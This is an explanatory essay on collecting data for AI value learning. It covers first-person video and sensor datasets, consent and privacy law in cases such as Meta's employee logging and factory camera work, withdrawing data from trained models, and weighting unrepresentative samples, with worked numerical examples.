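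Even an attempt to film everything would leave gaps, because volunteers will switch their cameras off. They are likely to do so during arguments, illness and sex, or when dealing with money, all situations where values matter a great deal. A model could then predict people's behaviour less well at home than at the supermarket. The proposal leaves open how much volunteers could withhold before the data lost its value. Designers can at least log when the camera was off and ask volunteers what kind of thing they were doing, so that they know how much is missing.

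### Asking people as they go

Experience sampling records how people feel without filming them. A phone prompts them several times a day, usually at unpredictable moments, to report what they are doing and how they feel. This suits designers who want to measure experienced utility. The late-night viewer would report a 4 at a quarter past eleven and a 1 at half past twelve, a drop that doesn't appear in the app's log.

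The drawback is that each person makes few reports. If the phone sends six prompts a day at random over 16 waking hours, then over two weeks about eight will arrive during the viewer's last hour and a half of videos each night (6 × 1.5/16 × 14 ≈ 7.9), which is enough for a rough average. Prompts can also change what they measure, since a viewer who stops to rate a video may decide to go to bed. Designers can check for this by comparing evenings with and without prompts. They should also look at when people don't answer, because someone in the middle of an argument probably won't reply to a prompt.

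Reports made in the moment can also miss what an experience later comes to mean to someone. *Towards Experience-Centered AI* (Gautam, Chandra and colleagues, 2025) describes lived experience as retrospective, emotional and dependent on context, and argues that systems should ask about people's goals instead of treating them as patterns in data. Someone nursing a dying parent might report exhaustion at every prompt, but a year later consider those weeks among the most important of their life. A designer who wants considered judgments would therefore have to ask again later.

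### What cameras and body sensors add

Body sensors can measure heart rate and sweating continuously, which may provide evidence about a person's feelings even when they are too busy to answer questions. But fear and excitement can both make the heart race, so researchers need some context to tell whether the experience was good.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded video, sensor data and self-reports together in *EgoIntrospect*. Sixty people each took part in one session of two to four hours, for 180 hours in total. They wore glasses that recorded video, sound and gaze, and a wristband, watch and ring that measured body signals and movement. Whenever they noticed a strong feeling, they sent a short message. Afterwards they watched the recording, labelled each emotion, rated its strength from 1 to 5 and explained what had caused it. Most earlier datasets relied on labels from outsiders,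 who can see what a person is doing but have to guess how it feels.

The participants, mostly young and Chinese, decided for themselves when to report a feeling, which probably favoured striking moments. Of the 281 moments in the emotion test, they labelled 98 as joy and only nine as boredom. The researchers also suggested that participants give at least ten commands to take a photo or video and ask an imaginary assistant at least 20 questions, so they may have made some of these requests more to meet the target than out of real need.

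Wang and colleagues then tested 21 AI models on recordings from 15 of the participants. The models had to recover the wearers' own answers, and other people attempted a sample of the same questions:

| What they had to infer | Chance | Best model | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of nine emotions the wearer felt | 11% | 62% | 79% |
| Which of four moments the wearer felt most (or least) strongly | 25% | 56% | 60% |
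| Which of four requests the wearer made, with the request muted | 25% | 65% | 79% |
| Which of four suggestions the wearer would accept | 25% | 56% | 68% |

The best models clearly learned something from the recordings. Chance is a weak standard for the first task, though, because always answering "joy" would score 35 per cent. Several of the smaller models scored lower than that. The human scores are rough because the samples were small, with only about ten questions on the strength of feelings. Newer models may have narrowed the gap since May 2026.

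The results for strength and suggestions are the most relevant to value learning. A reward function has to represent how much things matter, and neither models nor people judged this well from the outside. The suggestion results come closest to measuring whether an observer can tell what the wearer wanted. People who watched the clip and read a profile of the wearer still chose wrongly about a third of the time, so a better model might not solve the problem if the recording lacks the necessary information.

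Wang and colleagues tested which signals helped by adding them one at a time for two of the models, Kimi K2.5 and the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B. Transcripts of speech and surrounding conversation helped most consistently. They raised accuracy on emotions by about 4 percentage points for both models, and accuracy on muted requests by 3 points for Kimi and 11 for Qwen. This makes sense because people often say how they feel or what they are trying to do.

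Information about where the wearer was looking helped both models judge when the wearer would want to take a photo or video. It raised Kimi's accuracy from 44 to 64 per cent, though always answering "no" would have scored 66 per cent. The same information made both models slightly worse at picking out what the wearer would photograph, perhaps because the red circle marking the gaze interfered.

Adding body signals made almost no difference. Kimi got one fewer of the 281 emotion questions right, and Qwen got two more. This is weak evidence against body signals in general, because both are general-purpose models that the researchers did not train to interpret heart rate or sweating. A specialised model might find more. But the result suggests that a designer will gain little from buying wristbands and feeding the readings to an ordinary language model.

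Asking someone a couple of questions may help more than adding another sensor. When the researchers showed Kimi one or two of the wearer's own past answers about when an assistant could interrupt, its accuracy on similar questions rose from 60 to 68 per cent, though on a slightly smaller set of clips. Qwen gained about 3 points.

### Footage made for robots

Companies are now collecting so much first-person video that 25 million hours seems less far-fetched. The well-known research collection Ego4D has 3,670 hours from 931 wearers, according to the survey *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026). The start-up Memories.ai says its network recorded more than a million hours in one month, as Shao reports in *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (2026), and it aims to pass 10 million by March 2027. The retailer JD.com plans to collect 10 million hours in two years, with up to 600,000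 people taking part. Some of this material is public. NVIDIA has released 100,000 hours from a collection of a million, as O'Shei notes in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (2026). The company Lightwheel has released another 100,000 hours of tasks such as cleaning, assembly and shop work, which Paxton discusses in *EgoSuite-Open100K from Lightwheel* (2026).

The buyers mainly want to teach robots physical skills. Shao reports that they ask for varied workplaces and tasks, and for wrist cameras that record the moment a hand touches an object. A video of someone making coffee can show a robot how to hold the cup, but it doesn't show whether the person wanted coffee or made it only because a platform paid them.

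The main weakness of such footage as evidence of values is that somebody else usually chose the task. The garment worker folds and stitches cloth because that is her job. Her decisions to take the job and wear the camera reveal more about what she values, but she made them before the recording started, and they depended on what other work she could find. Collectors may also throw away the most useful moments. 易 describes a platform that pays only for valid hours and removes the rest. If the removed footage includes pauses, chats and changes of mind, the remaining footage will show people carrying out decisions but seldom making them.

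These collections also tend to cover many people but record little of each person's life. If JD.com reaches both of its targets, each person will contribute about 17 hours on average, compared with 25,550 hours for each volunteer in the lifelogging proposal. Repeated footage of one person doing the same thing has limited value for training a robot, but it is very useful for studying that person. *Ego-R1* (2025), a paper on reasoning about very long first-person videos, suggests tracking personal habits as future work, because one person's routine actions reveal stable patterns of behaviour. But a stable habit could come from a value, a mistaken belief or a lack of alternatives.

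Robot footage could still teach a system about values that many people share and express in how they work. A cook turns the pan handle away from a child, and a cleaner moves a family photograph carefully before wiping the shelf. Their instructions may not mention these actions, and the extra seconds they take show that people will give up some time for what they value. *EgoNormia* (2025) uses clips from Ego4D to test whether models understand social norms of this kind. The models did worse than humans, mainly because they failed to recognise which norms applied or ranked them wrongly. The test also shows that researchers can use first-person footage this way once people have added judgments about what the wearer should do.

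Collectors who wanted to support value learning could ask some wearers to review their own recordings and explain what else they had considered doing and why they didn't do it, since the video doesn't show this. In EgoIntrospect, labelling took three to four hours for each session of two to four hours. At that rate, covering 1 per cent of a million-hour collection would take around 12,000 hours, or six people working full time for a year, which is little work compared with the recording itself.

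### What speaks for each source

| Source | Best reason to use it | What to collect with it |
|---|---|---|
| Action logs | They cover many real choices over long periods | The options on offer, and what the person knew about them |
| Conversations with assistants | People give reasons and can answer questions | What the person did afterwards |
| Stories and other text | They include bad behaviour and show disapproval of it | Judgments from the people the system will affect |
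| First-person video | It shows the surroundings in which people act | The wearer's own account, and a log of when the camera was off |
| Body signals | They are continuous and need no effort from the wearer | Self-reports that show whether a reaction was pleasant |
| Experience sampling | It measures feelings before memory changes them | A later judgment about what the experience was worth |

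## Obtaining consent from the people recorded

Suppose a care company asks a home carer to wear a camera on her visits, and she signs a form agreeing to "the use of recordings to improve our AI". She has probably agreed to be recorded. It is much less clear that she has agreed to let the company train a model on the footage, infer her values from it, or use those values to decide how a robot treats other clients.

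She could sensibly give some of these four permissions and refuse others. She might be glad for a robot to learn how she lifts somebody out of a chair, but not want a system to infer that she is more patient with some clients than with others, because her employer could act on that. She might also let her own assistant learn that she skips paperwork to spend longer talking, but not want this habit to become the rule for every carer.

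| Permission | What the person agrees to | Who has to give it |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Someone captures and stores what they do | The wearer or user, and anyone else identifiable in the record |
| Training | A model learns from the record | The same people, unless the collector first removes them from it |
| Inference | Someone works out what they value | Each person whose choices or feelings the system analyses |
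| Influence | Their values help to decide how a system treats others | Each person whose inferred values go into the system |

The carer can't give any of these permissions for her client, or for the client's daughter who drops in. The company has to ask them too, or remove them from the footage. Blurring their faces may not be enough, since anyone who knows the household could still recognise them. The footage can also support inferences about bystanders, because a video of the carer giving way in an argument is evidence about the other person too. EgoIntrospect's participants watched their own recordings to label them, and a similar review would let wearers and bystanders delete scenes before anyone else saw them.

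The influence permission is the most debatable. A shopkeeper notices what customers buy and changes the stock for everyone, and nobody thinks this requires the customers' signed consent. That seems fair when each person has a tiny effect on a use they would expect, but less so when a system learns from a few hundred people or when its owner moves it to a new setting. Someone who helped to train a robot for private homes might object strongly to its use in a prison.

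### Factory workers in India

Shoba Kirubakaran packs aprons at a textile factory in Karur, in southern India. She was wearing a camera for the third time when she met a reporter for NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026). She learned from the reporter that the footage was for training robots to do her job. "Nobody told me anything about it," she said. NPR found that some Indian workers volunteer because they are paid for each hour they record, but that many others apparently have to wear the cameras without any explanation.

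Kirubakaran can't have agreed to train a robot she didn't know about. Even her permission to be filmed is doubtful because, by her account, she was told to wear the camera.

Explaining the purpose of the recording to Kirubakaran would solve only part of the problem. She earns $90 a month for working six days a week, about nine hours a day, or roughly 40 cents an hour, and says this is the only job she knows how to do. Someone in that position can't easily refuse. Paying her for the footage would be fairer but could make refusing even harder, since the extra 10 yuan (about $1.40) an hour that the Chinese garment worker received is more than three times Kirubakaran's wage. Her agreement would mean more if someone other than her supervisor asked for it, and if she could do the same work for the same pay without a camera.

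Objectways, a company in the same town that sells such footage to AI developers, also has people record themselves doing chores in a mock-up of a three-bedroom house. Consent is simpler there because recording is their job and no passers-by appear in the footage.

### Meta's logging of its employees

Meta's office staff had much more bargaining power than Kirubakaran, but at first they couldn't refuse to be recorded either. In April 2026, the company began installing software on US employees' work computers that recorded their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and took occasional screenshots. Roytburg reported in *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (2026) that the aim was to teach models basic skills such as using dropdown menus. Meta said it had safeguards for sensitive content and would use the data for no other purpose.

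When an employee asked about opting out, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, answered that there was "no opt out on your work provided laptop", according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. The software could record Gmail, and Bosworth suggested that anyone with concerns could avoid checking personal email at work. The same week, Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, which probably made it harder for employees to complain.

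More than 1,800 Meta employees signed a petition against the company's logging programme. In June, Meta let staff pause the logging for 30 minutes at a time and widened the exemptions. heise online's *After protests* reports that some employees had repeatedly ignored "the required consent". If employees have to consent, their consent doesn't show whether they want to be recorded.

Meta suspended the programme on 22 June, after it emerged that anyone at the company could read sensitive data about other employees. The material reportedly included private conversations and performance data, as Stan wrote in *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026). Meta's spokesperson said there was no indication that employees had improperly accessed any of it, according to Engadget's *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (2026). Still, an employee who accepted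 the logging because of the promised safeguards had consented to conditions that Meta didn't meet.

Business Standard reported in *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) that the programme was still suspended in mid-September. Meta said that taking part would be optional if the programme returned. But the company had not said whether it had already trained models on the data, so employees who objected couldn't tell whether there were any trained models to withdraw their data from.

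The stated purpose of Meta's programme covers recording employees and training on the recordings, but not inferring their values. Anyone who wanted to infer values from the same logs, for example from whose messages an employee answers first or which tasks they put off, should ask the employees for consent again. Inbox screenshots also contain messages from people who never worked for Meta and were not asked for consent.

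### Conversations with assistants

Companies that run AI assistants usually ask for permission through a setting, and in 2025 most of the largest turned it on by default for personal accounts. OpenAI trained on ChatGPT conversations unless the user turned this off. Google used adults' Gemini chats to improve its models on similar terms, and kept chats that human reviewers had seen for up to three years, even if the user deleted them. Anthropic had not previously trained on consumer chats by default, but in August 2025 it asked users to choose whether to allow it. The switch in its notice was already on, and leaving it on extended the storage of chats from 30 days to five years. Companies generally did not train on data from business accounts unless the customer agreed.

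Even after a ChatGPT user opted out of training, OpenAI could train on a whole conversation if the user rated an answer in it. Meta went further towards inferring what people want by using their conversations with its assistant to choose the posts and adverts they saw. This began in December 2025 in most countries outside Europe, and the only way to refuse was to stop using the assistant.

Because terms like these change often, anyone who trains on conversations should keep a dated copy of the terms and the default setting that applied when each conversation took place. Users also paste in emails and describe their families, and they can't consent for those people through an account setting.

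### What the law requires

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), anyone who processes personal data needs one of six legal grounds, and the two most relevant here are consent and legitimate interest. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and it requires a clear action, so a pre-ticked box doesn't count. Under the regulation's preamble, consent is presumed not to be freely given if people can't agree separately to different uses where separate consent would be appropriate. A European company that put all four permissions behind one signature would risk having no valid consent.

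Legitimate interest doesn't require anyone's agreement. The company must have a lawful aim, need the data to achieve it, and show that the rights and interests of the people concerned don't outweigh that aim. Those people can object on grounds relating to their own situation. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted that legitimate interest can justify training an AI model in some cases.

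Stricter rules apply to data about health, sexual orientation, political opinions, and religious or philosophical beliefs. Companies need explicit consent or another special exception to use such data, and the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that the rules also cover data that reveal such facts indirectly. This seriously constrains value learning, because a system that infers what matters to someone from their shopping and messages may well infer their religion too.

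Employees may fear what will happen if they refuse, so the Board's guidelines treat their consent as unlikely to be freely given unless refusing would have no bad consequences. Employers therefore usually need another legal ground, and even then national law may forbid the recording. In heise online's *Meta records employee mouse movements and keystrokes for AI training*, the law professor Valerio De Stefano says that logging like Meta's may be illegal in the EU. Italy forbids employers to log what employees do, and Germany allows keystroke logging only in exceptional cases, such as suspicion of a serious crime. The United States has no federal limit on monitoring workers, though some states require employers to tell them about it.

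Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission interprets the ban as covering inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices and heart rates. An employer therefore can't fit office staff with wristbands to estimate which tasks they enjoy, even if they all consent. The employer can still ask them how they feel, subject to the GDPR.

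The Council of the EU gave final approval to amendments to the Act in June 2026, as EUbusiness reported in *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The German trade publication KIberblick, in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), describes these amendments, in force since July, as postponing deadlines. They probably did not loosen a ban that already applied, but an employer should check the current text before relying on that.

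The GDPR may soon change too. On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU agreed its position on a package of amendments (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to KIberblick, the amendments would expressly allow companies to develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. They are not yet law, and the European Parliament is expected to settle its own position in February 2027.

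The campaign group noyb, in *AI* (2026), argues that the change would automatically put AI companies' profits above people's rights. KIberblick reads the text as still requiring companies to weigh their interests against those of the people affected, because that test is part of legitimate interest. KIberblick's reading seems closer to how the law works, but noyb is right to worry about people who were never customers. They can't object to the use of their data if they don't know a company has it.

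The Council would allow sensitive data in AI training only if it remains there incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that were technically impossible, keep it out of the system's outputs. A project that set out to infer people's religious or political values could hardly call the results incidental, so it should still plan to ask for explicit consent.

Two other changes would affect employees and buyers of footage. The Council would keep the GDPR's definition of personal data, as White notes in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. But under the rule that KIberblick describes, data with the identities removed would not count as personal for a buyer who couldn't identify the people. Buyers would find that hard to claim for videos that show people's faces and living rooms. It would also be easier for companies to refuse data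 access requests they considered unfounded or excessive. Workers have few other ways to find out what their employer has recorded. A study by the European Trade Union Institute, which Turki covers in netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026), concludes that the original proposal would weaken employees' data rights.

### The case for opt-out collection

Collecting data unless people object has advantages over asking them to opt in. Most users will never look for a setting that lets a company learn from them, so refusals and inattention skew an opt-in sample, which comes mainly from enthusiasts. A system that will affect people who are too busy to read settings should arguably learn from their values too. People who are constantly asked for permission also learn to click "yes" without reading, which makes their consent less meaningful.

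Leaving a data-sharing setting unchanged is poor evidence of agreement. Suppose that out of 100 users, 10 would say yes if asked, 20 would say no and 70 have no view. If sharing is opt-in and only the 10 who would say yes turn it on, the company gets data from 10 people. If sharing is opt-out and a quarter of those who would say no turn it off, the company gets data from 95 people, including 15 who would have refused. The 70 with no view count as refusing under opt-in and as agreeing under opt-out, although nothing about them has changed. Treating their silence as a choice is a crude revealed-preference inference, and a project meant to learn what people value should be especially careful to avoid it.

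Requiring every user to choose, with neither answer selected in advance, avoids most of the guesswork about whether they consent. Where that is impractical, opt-out seems defensible for training on ordinary service logs, provided that users get a clear notice and enough time to refuse before training starts. Opt-out is a bad basis for filming people, recording employees or inferring anyone's values, because the possible harm is greater and many of those affected will never see the setting. Designers can test an opt-out system by asking a random sample of the people who stayed in whether they knew about the collection and whether they mind. If many are surprised or object, staying in should not be treated as consent.

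### Withdrawing after a model has been trained

Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, but doesn't make earlier use of the data unlawful. Deleting a recording doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. Suppose 100 people rate a robot's manners and the average is 7. If someone who gave it a 2 withdraws and the company deletes that rating from its files, the published average is still 7. To remove the rating's effect, the company has to recalculate the average from the other 99 ratings, which gives 7.05.

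The company can subtract one person's rating from an average, but it can't subtract one person's recordings from a trained neural network. Training adjusts an enormous number of values in small steps, and each step depends on the ones before it, so one person's recordings slightly change what the model learns from everyone else's. The only sure way to remove their influence is to retrain the model without them, which may be very expensive.

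Researchers have proposed ways to reduce the computation needed to remove a person's data from a trained model. One is to divide people into groups, train a separate model on each group, and combine the models' predictions. If the lifelogging project put its 1,000 volunteers into 20 groups of 50, one withdrawal would mean retraining a model on 49 people's footage instead of 999 people's. However, each model learns from less data and may predict less accurately. Other methods adjust the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen the person's data. These methods take less computation but are harder to verify, since a model that no longer repeats someone's words may still make decisions that their data influenced.

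A collector can honestly promise to keep new recordings out of training for a set period, such as a month, so that no model is trained on recordings of anyone who withdraws in that time. If someone withdraws later, it can promise to delete the recording, leave it out of future models and retire the models already trained on it by a stated date. It can't promise to recall footage that it has published or sold, unless every buyer has agreed to delete it on request and does so.

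Inferred values can be easier to withdraw than recordings. If a system consults a person's conversation each time it makes a judgement on their behalf, as Blair and colleagues' did, deleting the conversation removes that person's values, provided nobody has trained a model on it. Designers who keep a separate reward function for each person and combine them afterwards can also delete one person's function and recalculate the combination. This is a good reason to avoid mixing everyone's values in a single network from the start.

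The European Data Protection Board's 2024 opinion allows national authorities to order the deletion of a model trained on unlawfully processed data. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete the face recognition models it had developed with users' photos. Such orders punish companies for breaking the law, so they do little for a volunteer who gave valid consent and later withdrew it.

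### Questions for a reviewer

1. Could people agree to recording, training, inference and influence separately, and did some of them refuse at least one? If everyone agreed to everything, the form may not have offered a real choice.
2. What did people understand? A reviewer can ask a few of them, without their employer present, what the recordings are for.
3. What would have happened to an employee who refused, and would their manager have known?
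4. How did the collector ask bystanders, and what did it do with footage of those who said no or whom nobody could ask?
5. If the collector relied on a default setting, how many people knew about it?
6. Does the system infer religion, politics, health or emotions, even indirectly, and what legal ground covers this in each country where it operates?
7. Has anyone used the data for a purpose that people didn't hear about when they agreed?
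8. If somebody withdraws tomorrow, which files, inferred values and models will change, and by what date?
9. Who else has copies, and can the collector make them delete these?

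## Sampling the people and situations the system will affect

Suppose the care company records 1,000 people at home for a month, with everyone's consent. It wants to learn whether its robot should phone a relative when somebody falls, even if that person asks it not to. The recordings' usefulness depends on their representativeness, which is how closely the people and situations in the data match those the system will affect.

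The company has to check separately whether the people it recorded resemble the clients its robot will serve, and whether the recorded moments resemble those in which the robot will act. A sample could match the clients perfectly and still contain very few falls. If each person falls once every three years on average, 1,000 people recorded for a month will have about 27 falls between them in 30,000 recorded days. Footage of 500 falls at one expensive nursing home would show many more falls but would not represent the clients as well.

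Whether a sample is representative depends on whom the system will affect. A sample that mirrors the national census might suit a public helpline, but it would include too few people over 80 for a company whose clients are mostly that age.

### Who gets left out

A company that learns from the buyers of its first robot will learn mainly from people who could afford one. The data will also leave out people who refuse to take part, and their refusal is often connected with their values. Somebody who turns down a home camera probably cares more about privacy than somebody who accepts one. People who don't speak a language the system supports will be missing too. Among those who do take part, the most active will supply the most data.

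Several of these problems affected OpenAssistant, a volunteer project that collected conversations for training AI assistants. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 volunteers wrote and ranked messages in 35 languages. But about half of the material was in English, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The project grew out of an English-speaking community of programmers and gained many Spanish messages because well-known figures in Spanish machine learning publicised it.

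A few "power users" also contributed a large part of the data, encouraged by points and leaderboards. If one user ranks 1,000 answers and 100 others rank ten each, half the rankings reflect one person's taste. Designers can avoid this by capping each person's contributions or giving each person the same total weight.

The project's best-known statistics are that 89.1 per cent of contributors were male and that their median age was 26. These come from a survey announced on the project's chat server and answered by 270 people, about 2 per cent of the volunteers. Kilcher and colleagues point out that active members were more likely to answer. The figures are therefore unreliable for the volunteers as a whole, but may describe fairly well the people who produced most of the data.

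Adding languages only partly makes a sample more representative. *AfriVoices-KE* (2026) describes speech in Kenyan languages, including Kikuyu, Somali and Maasai, collected from 4,677 contributors to support speech technology. About 64 per cent of the contributors had a college or university education, and only 5 per cent gave an age over 40. The published age shares add up to 60 per cent, so the age of many contributors is apparently unknown, but even among those with a known age, fewer than one in eleven were over 40. Anyone recording values would face the same recruitment problem. A system trained on such a sample might interpret an elderly Maasai speaker's words correctly but have little information about what people of that age want.

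### Millions of volunteers

The Moral Machine, a website launched in 2016, shows why even a huge sample can be doubtful. Visitors saw a self-driving car with failed brakes and chose who should die, for example three elderly pedestrians or three passengers. The scenarios varied nine factors, such as the number of people, their age and whether they were crossing legally. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed nearly 40 million decisions by 2.3 million people. The strongest preferences were for saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

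A sample this large almost eliminates random error, but it doesn't correct for bias in who chose to visit. Awad and colleagues say their sample was self-selected and probably close to the internet-connected, tech-savvy people who are interested in driverless cars. The number of respondents per country also varied widely, from 101 to 448,125 across the 130 countries they compared.

They had some evidence that the results didn't just reflect who happened to take part. About 490,000 visitors filled in a survey, and none of the six characteristics it covered, including age, gender, income and religion, reversed any of the nine preferences. This is reassuring about differences among visitors, but it doesn't show what people who never visited would have chosen. Countries differed more, in ways that matched known cultural differences. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in a group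 of mostly Asian and Islamic countries than elsewhere, and much stronger in a group dominated by Latin America. A car maker that sampled only one region would probably learn the right direction for most preferences, but could badly misjudge their strength.

### Recruiting people deliberately

Researchers who choose and pay their participants can get more representative samples. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, a collection of opinions about AI assistants, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. They set up separate studies in 33 countries so that the countries with the most active workers wouldn't dominate, and included samples of about 300 people each from Britain and the United States, matched to the census by age, ethnicity and gender. Participants described their values, then talked with several of 21 language models and rated the answers.

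Even so, everyone spoke English and worked through the same online platform, and the sample leaned towards white, Western and educated people. The two census samples were also somewhat skewed.

The models' rankings depended on who did the rating. Compared with the overall ranking, one model fell seven places among participants in Asia and another rose seven places among those in Africa. Some of this variation is noise, since Kirk and colleagues found that random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings.

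Their next experiment tested what happens when some people choose for everyone. They repeatedly drew small groups from the British and American samples, let each group pick its favourite model, and measured how much other people liked it. Groups of ten were more likely than groups of 100 to pick a model that people generally liked less. When only men chose, the result tended to be worse for everyone else.

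Groups of 100 white Americans seemed to pick models that suited the whole American sample at least as well as those picked by mixed groups, but non-white people were worse off. A good average can therefore hide a loss for a minority, so designers should check results for each group. How to weigh that loss against the majority's gain is a separate question about combining the values of people who disagree.

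HUMAINE, described in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), is a larger study of the same kind. The researchers recruited 23,404 people in Britain and the United States through their employer, Prolific. They balanced the sample across 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or politics. Each participant chose a topic, sent the same messages to two unnamed models from a set of 28, and said which was better.

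| Characteristic | Average difference between a model's rank in one group and its overall rank |
|---|---|
| Age | 2.8 places |
| Political affiliation | 1.5 places |
| Ethnicity | 1.3 places |

Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those over 55, and in Britain it fell from second to tenth between the same age groups. Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate, so a tiny change in opinion could move them several places. But this should have affected all three characteristics, so the larger shift for age is probably real. The study didn't stratify by gender, education or income, so it can't show whether age matters more than those. OpenAssistant's young volunteers would have been a poor guide to what older people want from an assistant.

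### Weighting the sample

Suppose the care company recorded 1,000 people, 800 under 60 and 200 over 60, but half of its clients are over 60. The company asks all 1,000 whether the robot should phone a relative after a fall even if the person who fell objects. Of the younger people, 70 per cent say yes, compared with 40 per cent of the older people.

The raw figure gives each respondent equal weight. The 560 younger supporters and 80 older ones make 640 out of 1,000, or 64 per cent. This is too high because the younger group supplied 80 per cent of the answers but makes up only half of the clients.

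Weighting corrects this by counting some people more than others. In a balanced sample of 1,000, each group would have 500 people, so the company divides 500 by the number it actually has:

| | Under 60 | Over 60 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People recorded | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Supporters | 560 | 80 | 640 |
| Weight of each person | 500/800 = 0.625 | 500/200 = 2.5 | |
| Supporters after weighting | 560 × 0.625 = 350 | 80 × 2.5 = 200 | 550 |

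The weighted figure is 550 out of 1,000, or 55 per cent. The company would get the same answer by averaging 70 and 40.

The price is precision. Each older person now counts four times as much as each younger one, so a few unusual older people can move the result. Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size:

effective sample = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The weights add up to 1,000. The squared weights are 0.390625 for each of 800 people and 6.25 for each of the other 200, for a total of 1,562.5. Dividing the square of 1,000 by 1,562.5 gives 640, which matches the number of supporters only by coincidence. The company's 1,000 answers are therefore about as informative as 640 from a properly balanced random sample. The margin of error grows from about 3 percentage points to about 4, a reasonable trade-off for removing an error of 9 points.

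HUMAINE makes a similar correction. Petrova and colleagues estimate how each age, ethnic and political group's opinion of a model differs from the average, then weight those differences by each group's share of the population. They treat the three characteristics separately and add up their effects, so the method would miss it if older Black Conservatives, for example, had views that those separate effects didn't predict.

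### What weighting can't repair

If the company had recorded nobody over 60, it would have no answers from older clients to weight. Support among all clients could be anywhere from 35 per cent, if every older client opposed the rule, to 85 per cent, if they all supported it. Recording five older people and 995 younger ones would barely help, because each of the five would have a weight of 100 and the effective sample size would be about 20.

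Volunteers who differ from the rest of their group are a more dangerous problem because the table doesn't show the difference. Suppose the company invited 800 older clients, and 600 turned down the camera, mostly because they disliked being watched. If only 20 per cent of those 600 support the rule, then adding those 120 people to the 80 supporters among the 200 who took part gives 200 of 800, or 25 per cent. True support among all clients is then the average of 70 and 25, which is 47.5 per cent, assuming the figure for younger clients is right. Weighting corrected the proportion of older people but still relied on the volunteers' opinions to represent them, so the company would wrongly report that most clients supported the rule.

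The company can check for this by asking the people who refused a month of filming that one question, without a camera. Many of them would answer it. The company can also compare those who agreed to filming immediately with those who agreed only after a reminder. If support is lower among the reluctant, it may be lower still among those who refused. Neither check is conclusive, because some people who refused filming will ignore the question too.

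### When demographics are a poor guide

Some recent evidence suggests that demographic balance matters less than HUMAINE implies. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) collected opinions from 550 people on 2,262 everyday dilemmas, with ten people judging each dilemma. In one, a manager who fears layoffs must decide whether to admit it to an equally frightened team. The researchers calculated how often each group preferred the action that showed a particular trait, such as empathy or assertiveness.

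The groups made very similar choices. Raters from England, the United States and elsewhere all preferred the empathetic action 42 per cent of the time. The largest gap between sizeable groups was 6 percentage points, with people under 35 choosing empathy 47 per cent of the time and those aged 45 to 54 choosing it 41 per cent of the time. A few gaps were larger, but they involved tiny groups, one of which supplied only 18 ratings.

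These averages over hundreds of dilemmas could hide disagreements. If 80 per cent of younger people and 20 per cent of older people chose empathy in one dilemma, and the proportions were reversed in another, both groups would average 50 per cent. The data can't rule this out for individual dilemmas, because typically only one or two of the ten people rating each one were under 35. Most raters were British or American, so the study also provides little evidence about differences between cultures.

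The result doesn't contradict HUMAINE, because people of different ages can like different assistants and still give a worried manager the same advice. But it makes it less likely that British and American age groups differ consistently in how much they favour empathy or caution.

People can disagree even when their groups' averages are similar. Raters were almost evenly split on some dilemmas, so much of the disagreement must have been between people of the same age, gender and nationality. In PRISM, too, Kirk and colleagues found that people who had asked practically the same question had different preferences.

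Even a large gap between groups is a weak guide to individuals. In the care example, support for the rule differs by 30 points between younger and older clients. Guessing that every client supports it would be right 55 per cent of the time, and guessing "yes" for the younger clients and "no" for the older would raise that to only 65 per cent. The robot would do much better to ask each client in advance.

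Experience may also matter more than age. A client whose family once moved them into a home against their will may feel strongly about phone calls to relatives, whether they are 50 or 90. The company should recruit some clients with such experiences. But it can't easily weight its sample by these experiences, because that requires knowing how common they are in the whole population, and censuses don't record whether a family has overruled someone. Age, gender and ethnicity remain useful partly because reliable figures exist for them. Designers should use them as a minimum check on who is missing from the sample, not as a description of what people value.

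### Ordinary days and rare emergencies

Weighting people correctly doesn't add missing situations. The company could record for longer, but some events are hard to observe however long it records. Awad and colleagues point out that nobody knows how often drivers have to choose between victims, because drivers who die can't report it and those who survive may not have realised they had a choice.

Designers can also seek out the rare situation, for example by recording clients who fall often. This would capture more falls per month, but frequent fallers may be more used to falling, or more tired of other people's concern, than a client who falls for the first time. Another option is to describe an emergency and ask people what they would want. Their answers are cheap to collect and can cover any situation, but people have to predict their own feelings.

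Failures in rare situations also barely change an average. Falls make up less than 0.1 per cent of the company's recorded days, so a system could handle all of them badly and still match what clients wanted on 99.9 per cent of days. The company should report results for falls separately, because how much a situation matters has little to do with how often it occurs.

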